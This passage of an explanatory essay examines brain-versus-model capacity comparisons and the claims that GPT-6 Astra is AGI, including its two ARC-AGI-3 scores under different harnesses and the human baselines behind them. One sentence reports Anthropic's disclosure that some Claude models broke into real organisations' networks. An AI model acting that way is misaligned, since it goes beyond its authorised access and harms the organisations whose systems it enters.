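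Comparing bits instead could reverse the claim. At 16 bits each, the model's ten trillion parameters take up 160 trillion bits. By the lowest estimates Carlsmith collected, a brain has 100 trillion synapses that each hold a quarter of a bit, or 25 trillion bits. Someone could use those figures to claim that the model stores six times as much as a brain. If a brain instead has 1,000 trillion synapses that each hold five bits, the model stores about 3% as much. Neither ratio is reliable, partly because a parameter probably holds less useful information than the 16 bits it occupies.

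The measure also poorly predicts what earlier machines could do. IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009 had 8.87 trillion synapses, or 9% of the human brain's total by the same count, but it couldn't do anything a cat does. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, or 2% of the brain's total. The measure also implies that xAI has been moving away from human-level AI, since Grok 4 had 3% and the company's newer model has 1.5%.

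An engineer can calculate from a count of ten trillion parameters that a model needs 20 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. But two models of this size could differ tenfold in training compute if one developer used ten times as much text as the other. That difference can matter a lot, as when Chinchilla outperformed the much larger Gopher after training on more text. The count also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. People learned more about what Claude models can do from Anthropic's disclosure that some had broken into real organisations' networks than they could from a parameter count.

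Finally, nobody had predicted what a model with a tenth of the brain's connections should be able to do, so no result could count against the comparison.

If the rumour is right, the model has fewer parameters than the brain has synapses by every usual count, and AI Magicx was wrong by a factor of at least ten. This doesn't show that the model has a tenth of a person's intelligence, and it is unclear what that would mean. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, compares intelligence scores with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, whereas diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Such a scale can rank things, but nobody can use it to calculate a tenth of anything. It is tempting to treat the mind as something that can be added up and divided because the connections it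 depends on can be.

### "AGI has arrived"

Results on tasks are better evidence than a parameter count, but they need checking too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was less specific and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

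Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dropped the qualifications and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), more than 10 million people had viewed the post by the next morning. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang pointed out in the post that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

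He gave the number of chips as "100K+" next to the name of a rack that holds 72, so some readers could have thought he meant 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million chips. Brockman had told Stratechery that the training run used more than 100,000 chips, which suggests the smaller figure is right. Neither number is evidence that Astra is an AGI.

Huang's standard for AGI is hard to identify. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026), so his belief can't have depended on how Astra performed six months later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the September post that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

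In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an organization of researchers who work on general intelligence, compares Astra's published results with tests proposed over the decades. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In the coffee test, credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines have to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

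For the imitation game, the society could cite results only from earlier GPT models. It found evidence that Astra does well on several proposed components of general intelligence, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles and hard mathematics, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. The society also found no generally accepted test for AGI.

The society also raises the question of which system did the work. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Someone who lists OpenAI's achievements as evidence about Astra would be crediting it with the work of a combination of models that nobody can buy.

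Sceptics can also change the standard. Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had helped write a different definition before switching to these tasks. The objection has some force, because most people would fail a test that requires achievements at the top of a profession. But Marcus and Brundage, unlike Huang, had written down their tasks and a passing score before Astra existed.

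### Two scores for one model

The most widely quoted evidence for the AGI claims was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few controls but no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed it to measure how efficiently a person or machine learns something new. When it launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%.

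ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model played the same 55 games both times. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information carries over between moves.

The standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the history when it got too long. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness.

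OpenAI had complained about this in July, five weeks before it released Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the harness then in use deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. The scores also depend on which games the player gets, since the public ones are easier than those ARC Prize keeps secret:

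| Player | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Secret | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning and summarises history | Public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester, by OpenAI's estimate | None | Public | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Secret | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning and summarises history | Secret | 99.9% |

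The comparison that spread, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, changes both the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site had printed it too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still an eightfold improvement. The opening paragraphs of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mention only the 99.9%.

That figure was also the best of six runs with the adapter, one at each level of reasoning effort. TNW reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The switch to a better run barely changed the result, but readers of the announcement could not have known about it.

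There are good arguments for each score. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ruled out special harnesses for official results before anyone knew how Astra would do, which favours 62.7%. The foundation made the rule because people had been writing harnesses with strategies for particular games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The case for 99.9% is that the adapter contains no strategies, any developer can use the same features, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. So 99.9% is a reasonable measure of how well Astra plays in the form that customers use, but 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models.

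### The people behind 100%

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching people, but only some of the people who took the test. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it then took the players who had completed that level and used their median number of moves as the baseline. A model's score for a level is:

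Level score = (baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline.

In March the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games while AI scored below 1%. These figures measure different things, as the 100% means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games, which players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester fits these results, although OpenAI had an interest in a low figure.

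momom2, a commenter on LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a method that would give them the result they wanted. The criticism of the headline is fair, since people who gave up don't lower the human figure, while a model that gives up gets nothing. But the same strict rules make Astra's result more impressive. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, so it learned these games faster than most of the people who managed to finish them.

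In April, after launch, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point and came months before Astra, so it can't explain either of Astra's scores.

ARC Prize's report on Astra includes a comparison with the brain. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much as a person. The foundation also calculated that a 20-watt brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, which would make Astra 500,000 times as expensive. This larger ratio compares the full price of a commercial service, including chips, buildings and profit, with only the cost of powering one organ.

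Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, but much weaker evidence of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the foundation warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had been achieved. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the test covers one specific part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough. OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would have to be shown across many jobs. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software.

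### When a capacity comparison is useful

Capacity comparisons help people plan hardware. Simulating every synapse in a human brain, at four bytes each, takes 400 terabytes of memory if there are 100 trillion synapses and 4,000 terabytes if there are 1,000 trillion. The tenfold range makes the budget uncertain, but the comparison isn't misleading, because it is used to estimate how much memory the simulation needs, not what the simulation will be able to do.

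Comparisons with the brain can also suggest an upper limit on the computation needed to match a person's abilities. The brain does everything a person's mind does with about 20 watts and at most 1,000 trillion synapses. If Carlsmith's range is right, 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to run a program with the same abilities. That limit applies to the best possible program, which might need far less if its design is better than the brain's. Programs that people know how to write might exceed the limit by a wide margin, and it doesn't include the computation needed to find or train a good program.

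A comparison between a machine and a brain is most reliable when used to rule out a lack of hardware as the reason for a failure. For example, someone might argue that human-level AI must wait for faster supercomputers. El Capitan's sustained speed on Linpack is 18 times the top of Carlsmith's range, so by his figures it is already fast enough to run a human-level program. The argument for waiting could still be right if matching the brain takes 2×10^21 FLOP/s, the estimate based on the network that imitated a single neuron, or if the shortage is in computing power for training.

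The roundworm that Seung cited is a clearer case. Even if each of its roughly 300 neurons needed a thousand times as much computation as the network that imitated a cortical neuron, El Capitan could easily provide enough computing power, so a shortage of hardware can't explain why the worm is hard to simulate.
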